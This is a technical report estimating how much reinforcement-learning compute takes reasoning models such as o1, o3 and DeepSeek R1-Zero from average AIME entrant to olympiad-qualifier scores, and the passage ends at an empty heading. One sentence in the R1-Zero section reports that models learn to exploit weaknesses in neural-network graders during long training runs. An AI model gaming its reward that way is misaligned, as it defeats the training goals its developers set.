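# How much reinforcement-learning compute takes reasoning models from competent student to olympiad level

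## The tests, the human marks and the compute being counted

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this kind of model famous. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed within months with R1.

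Both stages use computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in hours on a graphics processor (GPU). More compute usually raises a model's test score, but with diminishing returns. Over the middle of a test's range, each tenfold increase in compute, or order of magnitude, tends to add a similar number of points. The question is how many orders of magnitude of RL compute separate a model that scores like a competent student from one that scores like an olympiad contestant, and whether pretraining would need more for the same gain. Answering it requires a test that people also take, two human scores on that test, and a decision about which compute to count.

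### How RL with checkable answers works

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of the method. It reports on R1 and on R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions.

For each question the model writes 16 separate answers. In mathematics a program compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the submitted code against test cases. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, with equal weight.) The algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, then measures each answer against the other answers to the same question:

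A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The rarer the right answers are, the larger the advantage each one gets. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, no answer differs from the average and the question contributes no signal about correctness. This kind of RL therefore depends on a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason why it is hard to count the compute of the two stages separately.

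GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and it penalises drift from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

### What RL compute includes

Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in RL the model generates most of its own training material, one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network. A count of RL compute should therefore include both generating the attempts and updating the model.

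Each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, or 512 answers, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers. Guo and colleagues capped each answer at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. The answers also grew longer as training went on, so a late step used more compute than an early one. The training steps on a chart's horizontal axis are therefore only a rough measure of compute.

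Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, shows how to turn such settings into FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a small model with 14 billion parameters, went through 90 RL steps of 64 problems with 8 attempts each. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, which is a guess, that is about 460 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Generation adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the total by a third, or about 0.12 of an order of magnitude. Generation's share of GPU-hours can be much larger than its share of FLOP, because writing tokens one after another uses the hardware inefficiently.

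Outside estimates can be wrong by much more than that. Before DeepSeek published its settings, Epoch AI relied on an estimate that R1's RL stage had generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP. R1-Zero could not have produced more than about 0.21 trillion tokens, even if every answer had reached the length cap. R1's first RL stage had the same batch size and the lower cap, so it would have needed more than 100,000 steps to reach 2 trillion tokens. The estimate is very probably too high by a factor of ten or more. An error like this shifts a whole training curve along the compute axis without changing the distances between its points, so it has little effect on a count of RL orders of magnitude, but it can seriously distort a total that adds RL compute to pretraining compute.

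Inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer a question, is separate from training compute and can raise scores substantially without further training. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solves 74% of the problems on a mathematics contest with one attempt each, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts is used, and 93% when a learned scoring function picks from 1,000 attempts. The single-attempt score, known as pass@1, is the fair measure of training. It still partly reflects inference compute, because RL leads models to write longer answers.

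### AIME and its human scores

That contest was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a middle stage in selecting the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets the exam, which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There is no partial credit, and a guess is unlikely to be right. A program can mark the answers instantly, which makes the exam convenient for testing models and similar to the problems used to train them in RL.

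Students qualify for the AIME through an easier contest, the AMC, which has one version for younger students (AMC 10) and one for older students (AMC 12). The MAA promises places to at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12, though recent cut-offs have let in roughly 13–15% of those who sit the AMC 12. AIME entrants are therefore the top scorers among students who had already chosen to enter a mathematics competition.

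Entrants still averaged only 5.89 correct answers out of 15 on the 2024 AIME I and 5.45 on the AIME II, or about 5.7 (38%) when pooled. An official MAA record, *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants* (2010), gives the full distribution of scores for 6,528 students. Their mean was 4.92, half of them solved four problems or fewer, and five solved all fifteen.

The low mark for "competent student" is therefore 38% on AIME 2024. This is a demanding standard, since most able school-leavers would never have sat the paper. The human average also varies with each year's questions. It was about 29% in 2023 and about 41% in 2025, so comparing a model's score on one year's paper with the human average from another can shift the low mark by ten points.

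The natural choice for the high mark is the score that earns an invitation to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). No single AIME score earned one in 2024, because MAA ranked candidates on an index equal to the AMC 12 score plus ten times the AIME score. The cut-offs ran from 220 to 248, depending on which papers a student had taken. Areteem's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards*, a table kept by a tutoring organisation, lists the AMC 12 scores that marked roughly the top 1% and top 5% in the autumn of 2023. Subtracting one of these scores from a cut-off, dividing by ten and rounding up gives the number of AIME problems a student with that score still had to solve.

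| AMC 12 result, autumn 2023 | Needed on AIME I | Needed on AIME II |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, version A (136.5) | 11 | 9 |
| Top 1%, version B (139.5) | 11 | 9 |
| Top 5%, version A (112.5) | 14 | 11 |
| Top 5%, version B (115.5) | 14 | 12 |

Eleven out of 15, or 73%, is a reasonable single figure. It is near the middle of the table, and for years students could qualify for the USAMO with an AIME score of 11 if they had reached the AIME through a separate proof-writing contest and so might have no AMC score. The 2010 distribution is consistent with this figure. About 10% of entrants that year scored 10 or more, on a paper with a lower average, and MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) puts the share invited to the olympiad or its junior version at about 11%.

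The 2024 cut-offs call for some caution. MAA's *Competition Updates* (2024) acknowledges that parts of version A of that season's AMC 10 and 12 leaked beforehand, which could have raised scores and therefore the index. The effect looks small, because the cut-offs for students who took the leaked AMC 12 paper were slightly lower than for those who took version B, as were the scores marking the top 1% and top 5%.

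In its own comparison with the olympiad, OpenAI used a more generous score for o1. It placed the model above the USAMO cut-off based on 13.9 problems out of 15, a score obtained by choosing among 1,000 attempts. With a single attempt, o1 averaged 11.1, almost exactly the high mark.

Qualifying for an olympiad is also much easier than winning a medal at one. MAA planned to invite about 600 students to the two American olympiads in 2026. USAMO contestants write full proofs for six problems over nine hours, and MAA awards gold to about 6% of them, silver to about 12% and bronze to about 18%. The six members of the international team are chosen through further training and selection. A model that scores 73% on AIME has the short-answer score of a student who qualifies for an olympiad, but that score is no evidence that it can write a proof.

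The strongest models passed this range long ago, and LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* lists a perfect score at the top of its table. AIME is therefore useless for ranking them, but it is still useful here because the improvement this report examines happens at lower scores.

### Codeforces ratings

The usual yardstick for programming is Codeforces, a website that holds frequent contests in solving algorithmic problems. It gives each participant a rating, which the site's founder, writing as MikeMirzayanov (2015), describes in *Open Codeforces Rating System* as an extension of the Elo system used in chess from two players to many. The chance that one contestant places above another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It is about 75% for a 200-point lead and about 90% for a 400-point lead. After each contest, the site calculates where each contestant should have finished, given the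 ratings of the field, and moves each rating part of the way towards the level that fits the actual result.

A model's rating is an estimate from simulated contests. OpenAI allowed its models 10 submissions per problem and reported ratings of 808 for the older GPT-4o (11th percentile among humans), 1,258 for o1-preview (62nd) and 1,673 for o1 (89th). Guo and colleagues place R1's rating of 2,029 at the 96th percentile.

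Codeforces has no equivalent of an olympiad invitation, so any pair of marks is a convention. A rating of 1,250 is a sensible low mark, a little above the middle of the field. The top 11% begins at about 1,700, but this is a weaker standard than the top 11% on the AIME because anyone can enter Codeforces. A version of o1 with extra programming training, rated 1,807, finished in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with help from a strategy for choosing which of its many candidate programs to submit. A high mark of 2,000 leaves some margin above that model's rating. The two marks are 750 points apart, a gap large enough for the stronger contestant to finish ahead nearly 99 times in 100. Ratings, unlike percentages, have no fixed maximum, so a curve of ratings needn't flatten because models are approaching a maximum score.

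### RL width and total-compute width

Suppose that over some stretch of training the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. Write R for RL compute and g for the points gained per order of magnitude:

score = a + g × log10(R)

Let R_L be the compute at which the model reaches the low mark and R_H the compute at which it reaches the high mark. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant a, and leaves

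W = log10(R_H / R_L) = (high mark − low mark) / g

W is the RL width, measured in orders of magnitude of compute. On AIME 2024 the numerator is 73 − 38 = 35 points. A curve that gains 10 points per order of magnitude has a width of 3.5. If it gains 20, the width is 1.75, so reaching 73 points takes about 56 times as much RL compute as reaching 38.

W depends on a ratio, so the unit of compute cancels out. FLOP and GPU-hours give the same answer as long as the hardware runs equally efficiently throughout. Even a chart with an unnumbered logarithmic axis, like OpenAI's for o1, can in principle give a width if one can establish how far apart the orders of magnitude are.

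The choice of high mark matters more. Over the two 2024 papers together, a student in the top 1% on the AMC 12 needed about 67% to qualify, and one in the top 5% needed about 85%. Replacing 73% with these marks changes the numerator to 29 or 47 points, and a width of 1.75 orders of magnitude becomes 1.45 or 2.35, so a claim that rests on a difference of half an order of magnitude is fragile.

Total-compute width measures the same climb against everything spent on training. If P is the pretraining compute of the model, then

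total-compute width = log10( (P + R_H) / (P + R_L) )

Suppose a model is pretrained with 100 units of compute and reaches the low mark after 1 unit of RL and the high mark after 100. Its RL compute increases a hundredfold, so its RL width is 2. Its total compute rises from 101 units to 200, so its total-compute width is only 0.3. The total-compute width can never exceed the RL width. The two are close only when RL uses far more compute than pretraining even at the low mark. When RL is a tiny fraction of total compute, the total-compute width is close to zero, however large the RL width is.

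This gap causes much of the confusion about whether RL is "faster" than pretraining. Suppose pretraining alone could produce the same climb in 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with an RL width of 2. Pretraining would be faster by that measure, but it would multiply total compute by about 30, while the RL route in the example only doubles it. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. The RL width describes how steeply a model improves as RL compute grows, and the total-compute width is closer to what a developer has to pay.

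### Why the starting point needs care

A logarithmic compute axis has no zero, so a model that has had no RL can't be plotted on it, even though it has a test score. R1-Zero's starting point, for example, solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 before any RL.

A range that begins near the untrained model can be made as wide as one likes by choosing an earlier starting point. If every step uses the same compute, R1-Zero's run of 10,400 steps spans four orders of magnitude counted from step 1, three from step 10 and two from step 100. It spans nearly seven if counted from the first of its 5.3 million answers. The extra orders of magnitude use very little compute, and the score hardly changes over them.

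A simple curve that allows for the flat beginning shows how quickly this gets out of hand:

score = S_0 + g × log10(1 + R / R_0)

S_0 is the untrained score, and R_0 is the amount of RL compute at which improvement becomes noticeable. Well beyond R_0, the curve is nearly straight, with a slope of g. The figures below use 15.6% for S_0, 73% for the high mark and 20 points for g, which is an invented round number.

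| Low mark | Width from the straight-line formula | Width along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 20% | 2.65 | 3.05 |
| 16% | 2.85 | 4.20 |
| 15.7% | 2.87 | 4.81 |

The two methods agree when the low mark is 38%. Lowering the mark from 16% to 15.7%, a difference no test of this size could detect, adds 0.6 of an order of magnitude to the true width but almost nothing to the formula's estimate. The average AIME entrant's score is a good low mark for R1-Zero partly because it is well above the model's starting score. If a model already scores above 38% before RL starts, its RL curve has no low mark to measure from, so the RL width of this range doesn't exist.

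The measurement can also fail at the upper end. Scores can't exceed 100%, and a given training recipe may level off sooner, at an asymptote that more compute won't raise. If the high mark is above the asymptote, the true width is infinite, but extending a straight line from the steep part of the curve will still give a finite number. Both marks therefore have to lie within the measured range. R1-Zero meets this condition on AIME 2024, where its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though part of the rise was a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers.

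## OpenAI's charts of AIME score against reinforcement-learning compute

OpenAI's models improved over the same range of AIME scores as R1-Zero, and OpenAI has published two charts of their scores during training. An RL width can be calculated from the spacing of the charts' axes, though neither chart gives an absolute amount of compute.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 included two scatter plots of pass@1 accuracy on the AIME, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. On each plot, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

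Readers can work out the scale of a logarithmic axis without numbers because its tick marks bunch together before each power of ten. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, judged in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that both plots cover almost exactly two orders of magnitude. He read the training plot as showing a rise in score from about 33% to about 66% over that hundredfold increase in compute. A fuller version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reproduces a later OpenAI printing of the chart with relative compute numbers on the axis, which confirm the span.

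The score rises 33 points over two orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 16.5 points per order. The low mark of 38% and the high mark of 73% are 35 points apart, so at that slope the RL width is about 2.1 orders of magnitude.

The low mark is inside the plotted range, but reaching the high mark of 73% means extending the line by about 0.4 of an order of magnitude. That extension is plausible, because the finished o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024. OpenAI gave o1 its maximum thinking time in most of its published tests, and the dots on the training plot may come from shorter thinking. Training may also have continued past the last dot.

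At the low-compute end, the chart starts at a score of 33%. GPT-4o, the ordinary language model that OpenAI used for comparison, solved 9.3% of AIME 2024 at pass@1. Whatever raised the score from 9.3% to 33% came before the first plotted point, so the chart doesn't show how much compute it took.

### The o3 chart

OpenAI showed the second chart in April 2025, during the livestream that launched o1's successor, o3. Epoch AI found it at 18:45 in the recording and noted that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen. The chart covers four orders of magnitude of reinforcement-learning compute, the first three for o1 and the fourth for o3.

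Ord read the scores as rising from about 26% to about 88%. The rise of 62 points over four orders of magnitude of compute works out to 15.5 points per order, close to the slope of the first chart. The marks for competent student and olympiad level are now both inside the measured range, so this chart is the better basis for estimating the compute gap between them.

Ord presents the second chart as confirmation of the first, but only the last of the second chart's four orders of magnitude of compute is clearly new evidence. The other three also describe o1 and may come from the same training run, so the agreement between the two slopes is weaker support than it looks.

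### Whether the axis counts RL compute or total compute

OpenAI labelled neither axis fully. If the o3 chart plotted total training compute, its slope would give the increase in total compute between competent-student and olympiad level. Reading that as RL compute would greatly overstate how much RL was needed.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reprints the pair of o1 plots and describes the training plot as showing the effect of additional RL training.

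Epoch AI argued that the compute axis on the o3 chart shows reinforcement-learning compute rather than total training compute. The first version of o1 on the chart used four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 but solved about a quarter of the problems. Frontier models struggled with the AIME until late 2024, so a model trained with that little total compute would probably have done very badly. A total-compute axis would also imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on top of severely incomplete pretraining, which would make little sense.

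Simple arithmetic points the same way. Every checkpoint, or saved version, of a model carries the whole of its pretraining compute P. For the total to grow ten thousandfold from the first checkpoint to the last,

P + R_last = 10,000 × (P + R_first)

so R_last, the RL compute of the final model, would have to be at least 9,999 times P. Epoch AI thought it most likely that the RL stages of both o1 and o3 were smaller than the largest training runs of the time. The arithmetic assumes that o1 and o3 share one pretrained model, which Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that they do: GPT-4o. Even if they are wrong, a thousandfold rise in total compute over o1's part of the chart would require RL to use at least 999 times as much compute as pretraining.

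OpenAI's account of o3 is also consistent with the axis measuring RL compute. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my* (2024), attributed the model to scaling reinforcement learning beyond o1. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that large-scale RL improves with compute in the same way as GPT pretraining. OpenAI had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains.

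It is unclear exactly what OpenAI counts as RL compute. The figure might leave out the compute used to generate attempts, or include some training on worked solutions. An omission would distort the width only if the omitted part's share of total compute changed during training. Leaving out generation would probably distort it little, because the FLOP spent on generating attempts and on learning from them rise together as answers lengthen.

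### Turning the slope into a width

The simplest calculation uses round scores of 35% for a competent student and 85% for an olympiad contestant. At 15.5 points per order of magnitude of RL compute, the 50-point gap corresponds to 3.2 orders of magnitude, which is the source of the estimate that about three separate the two levels.

Moving the low mark to 38%, the actual average of AIME 2024 entrants, changes the width only slightly, to 3.0. Lowering the high mark from 85% to the central figure of 73% matters much more, reducing the width to 2.3. The 85% mark was roughly what a student at the top-5% line on the AMC 12 needed.

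These calculations treat the curve as a straight line, which is accurate only over part of a test's range. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) explains that results plotted against a logarithmic compute axis tend to look straight while a model scores between about 20% and 80% on a benchmark. Over a longer range they form an S-curve that is flat at both ends. Even repeated guessing, in which a model tries a problem many times and keeps any correct solution, produces this shape, so we can learn little about how the training works from the fact that OpenAI's dots form a straight line.

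One way to allow for the S-curve is to assume that compute adds a constant amount to the log-odds of a correct answer instead of to the percentage. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

L(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the value rises without limit as p approaches 1. On the o3 chart the slope is then

(L(0.88) − L(0.26)) / 4 = (1.99 + 1.05) / 4 = 0.76 per order of magnitude

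The same calculation for the o1 chart gives a slope of 0.69. Dividing the log-odds distance between two marks by each slope gives a width that can be compared with the straight-line width.

| Low and high marks | o3 chart, straight line | o3 chart, log-odds | o1 chart, straight line | o1 chart, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 85% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 38% and 85% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
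| 38% and 73% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 38% and 67% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The choice of curve changes the estimated increase in RL compute by at most 0.4 orders of magnitude, while the choice of high mark changes it by more than one. With a low mark of 38% and a high mark of 73%, the o3 chart implies a 90- to 180-fold increase. With a high mark of 85%, the increase is between about 850- and 1,100-fold. The o1 columns are less reliable for 85% because that score is far above any on the o1 training plot.

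Ord's headline figure, a factor of 10,000, is larger because it covers a larger rise in score, from 20% to 80%, and because it is rounded up. For those 60 points, the o1 slope gives 3.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,300, and the o3 slope gives 3.9, a factor of about 7,400.

### Errors in reading the charts

Values read off a chart will be wrong by a point or two. If both ends of the o3 curve were off by three points in opposite directions, the slope would be between 14 and 17 points per order of magnitude, and a straight line would take between 2.5 and 2.1 orders of magnitude to rise from 38% to 73%. If the horizontal axis covered 3.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4, the estimate of 2.3 orders of magnitude for that rise would fall to 2.0. Neither error would change the estimate by more than about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

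The o3 chart's edition of the exam is also uncertain. Ord says it is a different version of the AIME from the one in the o1 chart. It is plausibly the 2025 exam, because OpenAI used that one to compare the cost and performance of o1 and o3 in the launch announcement. Students averaged about 41% that year. If the low mark is 41% and the high mark is still 73%, the width on the o3 chart is 2.1 on a straight line and 1.8 in log-odds.

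The high mark might move as well. MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) shows that candidates were ranked on the same index in 2025, so the AIME still had no single qualifying score. If the cut-offs rose along with the average, both marks would move up and the width would change less.

OpenAI's AIME scores are easy to mix up because the company measured them in different ways. Simon Willison, a software developer who took notes during the December 2024 preview of o3, recorded a chart of AIME 2024 results with o1-preview at 56.7%, o1 at 83.3% and o3 at 96.7%. The first two match the scores OpenAI had earlier reported for the most common answer among 64 attempts. Comparing o3's 96.7% with o1's pass@1 score of 74% would make a tenfold increase in RL compute appear to add 22 points. The gain within the December chart is 13 points, and even that compares answers after voting,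 so it can't replace a training curve.

### What changed between o1 and o3

A curve of score against compute isolates the compute needed to move between two scores only if nothing else changes along it. That may be roughly true within o1's part of the chart, but other things changed between o1 and o3.

If Kourabi and Patel are right about the shared base, better pretraining does not explain the gain, but other things did change. OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and for the first time its models could work with images in their chain of thought. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI tested two checkpoints of o3, the later of which had additional and more recent training data. New data might have raised the score at any level of compute.

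Tool use probably did not directly inflate the last points on the chart. The training curve ends at 88%, well below the 98.4% that o3 scored on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter. OpenAI warned against comparing results like the 98.4% with those of models that have no tools.

RL aimed at other skills has the opposite effect. If a larger share of o3's RL compute went on browsing, images and programming, the compute that improved its mathematics grew by less than a factor of ten. The chart would understate how fast scores rise with the compute spent on mathematics, and the width for a model trained on mathematics alone would be smaller.

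These complications weaken the estimate of three orders of magnitude for the climb to 85% more than the estimate of two for the climb to 73%. The straight line through the ends of the o3 chart reaches 38% about 0.8 of an order of magnitude from the left edge and 73% at 3.0, almost exactly where o1 stops and o3 begins, so the climb between those scores depends mainly on o1. The result is similar if o3 is left out. If o1 finished its three orders of magnitude at 74%, as it did on AIME 2024, its own slope would be 16 points per order, and the climb from 38% to 73% would take 2.2 orders. The climb to 85% takes place partly in the o3 segment, where the effect of compute can't be separated from the effect of new data and methods.

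### Longer answers

OpenAI apparently did not hold answer length constant on either chart, so both curves probably include some benefit from longer thinking. It described the step from o1 to o3 as an increase in both training and inference compute.

Ord read the right-hand o1 plot as a rise from about 20% to about 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference compute, or 30 points per order of magnitude. If o1's answers had tripled in length during the hundredfold increase in training compute, that alone could account for about 14 of the 33 points it gained. The tripling is only an example, and an early checkpoint might make poorer use of extra thinking than the finished model. But a width measured with a fixed limit on thinking could be considerably larger than the two orders of magnitude above. For most purposes the relevant width is the one measured without a fixed limit, because developers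 want reasoning models to use longer answers, though these add to the cost of each use.

In the discussion below *How well does RL scale*, a forum copy of the essay, Ord worked out how longer answers affect training compute. If the average answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, total RL compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. On that assumption, an RL width of 2.3 orders of magnitude in compute corresponds to a little over one order of magnitude in training steps. Another participant generalised the result: if length grows as the number of steps to the power k, compute grows as the number of steps to the power k + 1.

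Ord was unsure of the argument, which rests on "a couple of biggish assumptions", as the reply puts it. The same participant pointed out that the argument suggests a remedy, which is to keep answers short during training so that the developer can run more steps with the same compute. The score might not rise faster as a result, since the model would lose some of the benefit of thinking at length.

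### Whether another developer would see the same slope

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to drawing strong conclusions from these charts because they lack numbers, have few data points, and show scaling trends that are sensitive to details OpenAI has kept private. It adds that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer RL recipe gained more than twice as many points per order of magnitude of compute as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope would cut the compute increase needed for the same gain from 2.3 orders of magnitude to about 1.1.

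OpenAI's early recipe probably left room for improvement, because RL was then a small part of the cost of training, as Epoch AI notes, and the company could get large gains without using the compute efficiently. Better training problems and methods have probably steepened the curve since. The widths from the o1 and o3 charts are best taken as measurements of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, and would be a poor forecast for a developer starting now.

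Public discussion has relied on OpenAI's old charts for lack of newer ones. In a talk in May 2025, a month after the o3 launch, OpenAI's Dan Roberts was still showing the September 2024 plots. Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025) has a Chinese transcript of the talk. In November 2025, Ord knew of no OpenAI training curve for any benchmark other than the AIME. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, Ord had only charts of score against answer length, and inferred from them that the model might have had ten times as much RL as o3. Epoch AI's critique of February 2026 also deals with the o1 and o3 curves.

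## Training records published by DeepSeek and other open developers

DeepSeek published the number of training steps, the length of the model's answers and the hardware for R1-Zero, all of which OpenAI's charts omit. It also published a score curve that starts below the average AIME entrant's score and ends above the olympiad mark. The run gives a second measurement of RL width, from a different company and a different pretrained model, although converting its steps into compute takes some assumptions.

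### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained this model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human solutions would narrow what the model tried.

DeepSeek also chose not to have a second neural network grade the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such graders in long training runs.

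DeepSeek first described the run in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, which gives a final AIME 2024 score of 71.0%. The *Nature* paper that followed in September gives 77.9%. The two figures appear to come from different points in training. The preprint's charts end at around step 8,000, while the full run continued to step 10,400 and included the jump that came with the longer answer limit at step 8,200.

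The *Nature* chart also has a horizontal line for the average human entrant's score. In their supplement, Guo and colleagues put that score at 37.8%, which matches the low mark of 38%.

Mathematics made up about a third of the reasoning problems. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests up to international olympiads, and a larger combined number on programming, science and logic. The RL compute discussed below covers all these subjects. A run on mathematics alone might have needed less compute to reach each mark, but the RL width depends on the ratio of the two amounts, and that ratio would be the same if the mix of subjects stayed constant throughout training.

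On Codeforces, R1-Zero ended at 1,444, well short of the high mark of 2,000, so the run can give a width for mathematics only.

### Where the curve crosses the human marks

R1-Zero scored about 45% at step 2,000, 55% at step 4,000 and 67% at step 8,000, so it passed the human average of 38% before step 2,000. From step 2,000 to step 8,000 it gained 22 points, or about 37 points per tenfold increase in steps. If that trend also held earlier, it reached 38% at about step 1,300. If its score instead rose evenly from 15.6% at the start to 45% at step 2,000, it reached 38% at about step 1,500.

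R1-Zero probably passed the high mark of 73% with the jump at step 8,200, or soon after. Going from step 1,300 to step 8,200 is a 6.3-fold increase in training steps, or 0.80 orders of magnitude.

Part of that jump came from letting the model write longer responses, which is closer to adding inference compute than to adding RL. A line extended from the points before that change reaches 73% at about step 11,700, an increase of 0.95 orders of magnitude in steps.

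These readings are approximate. Each point DeepSeek plotted is the average of 480 answers, 16 to each of the 30 questions in the two 2024 exam papers, and random variation in the answers alone can shift it by about two percentage points. The preprint's 71.0% is also about four percentage points above the curve near step 8,000. An error of that size at one end would change the width in steps by about 0.1.

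Because of the jump, the choice of high mark matters less here than on OpenAI's charts, at least among the lower marks. R1-Zero reached 67%, the mark for a student in the top 1% on the AMC 12, at about step 8,000, only 200 steps before it probably reached 73%. It never reached 85%, the mark for a student at the top-5% line, so we can't tell from this run how much training that climb takes.

Each doubling of training steps between 2,000 and 8,000 added 10 to 12 points, so the curve does not flatten on a logarithmic axis. It seems to flatten towards the end only on a linear axis, which could give the impression that RL was nearing its limit.

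Scores on easier problems did level off. On MATH, a broader set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run. AIME accuracy would evidently level off somewhere above 73%, but the run doesn't show where.

### Whether the model had seen the exam

V3-Base's training data runs to July 2024, after AIME 2024 took place, so it could have included pages discussing the exam's questions. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company acknowledges that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. It also took its mathematics RL problems from competitions held before 2023.

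R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, solved 75% of the later AIME 2025, not far below its 79.8% on the 2024 papers. Memorised answers therefore probably explain little of its 2024 score. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, fell further, from 39.2% to 22%, even though human entrants did slightly better in 2025. That drop could easily be chance because the exams have so few questions. If leaked questions did lift the early part of R1-Zero's curve, the model reached the low mark too early and the true width is smaller.

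The same check supports 73% as the high mark. R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 on a 2024 AMC 12 paper, and DeepSeek gives the USAMO qualifying index as 251.5. A student with R1's AMC score would have needed 10.8 correct answers on the AIME to qualify, which in practice means 11 out of 15, or 73%. R1 averaged 11.3.

### Converting steps into tokens and FLOP

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates from DeepSeek's chart that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps and had reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of that period. Those figures are consistent with steady growth from a short start. Suppose the average length was 500 tokens at the beginning and grew by 0.875 of a token per step:

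length at step s = 500 + 0.875 × s

Each step used 512 answers, so the total number of tokens up to step s is

tokens(s) = 512 × (500 × s + 0.4375 × s²)

The squared term dominates after the first thousand steps or so. The table applies the formula to both marks.

| Point on the curve | Step | Answers so far | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mark, 38% | 1,300 | 0.67 million | 0.7 billion |
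| High mark, 73%, with the jump | 8,200 | 4.2 million | 17 billion |
| High mark, 73%, on the extended line | 11,700 | 6.0 million | 34 billion |

With the jump, the width is 1.4 orders of magnitude in tokens and 0.80 in steps. On the extended line, it is 1.7 in tokens and 0.95 in steps. Using steps to measure compute would therefore make the climb look much shorter than it was. The token width depends moderately on the assumed starting length of answers. If answers began at 1,000 tokens and still averaged 4,000, the width with the jump would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2.

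Longer answers also take more compute per token. To write each new token, a model compares it with everything it has already written, an operation called attention. In V3, attention requires an unusual amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that at a context of 4,000 tokens, attention roughly doubles the FLOP needed to generate a token, from 2 to 4 per active parameter. Learning from the answer takes about 4 more, so the total rises from about 6 FLOP per active parameter at very short contexts to about 8. This adds about 0.1 to the width.

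R1-Zero's RL width on AIME 2024 is then about 1.5 orders of magnitude in FLOP, a thirtyfold increase. Without the change in length limit, it would be about 1.8, or roughly sixtyfold. The width estimated from OpenAI's charts was 2.0 to 2.3 for the same rise in score. R1-Zero gained about 19 to 23 points per order of magnitude of RL compute, compared with about 16 for OpenAI's model.

That difference is small given that both companies' charts can only be read approximately. DeepSeek may have had a more efficient recipe, or a pretrained model better suited to it. Judging by both records, going from average entrant to olympiad qualifier takes 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude more RL compute.

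### How much compute the run used

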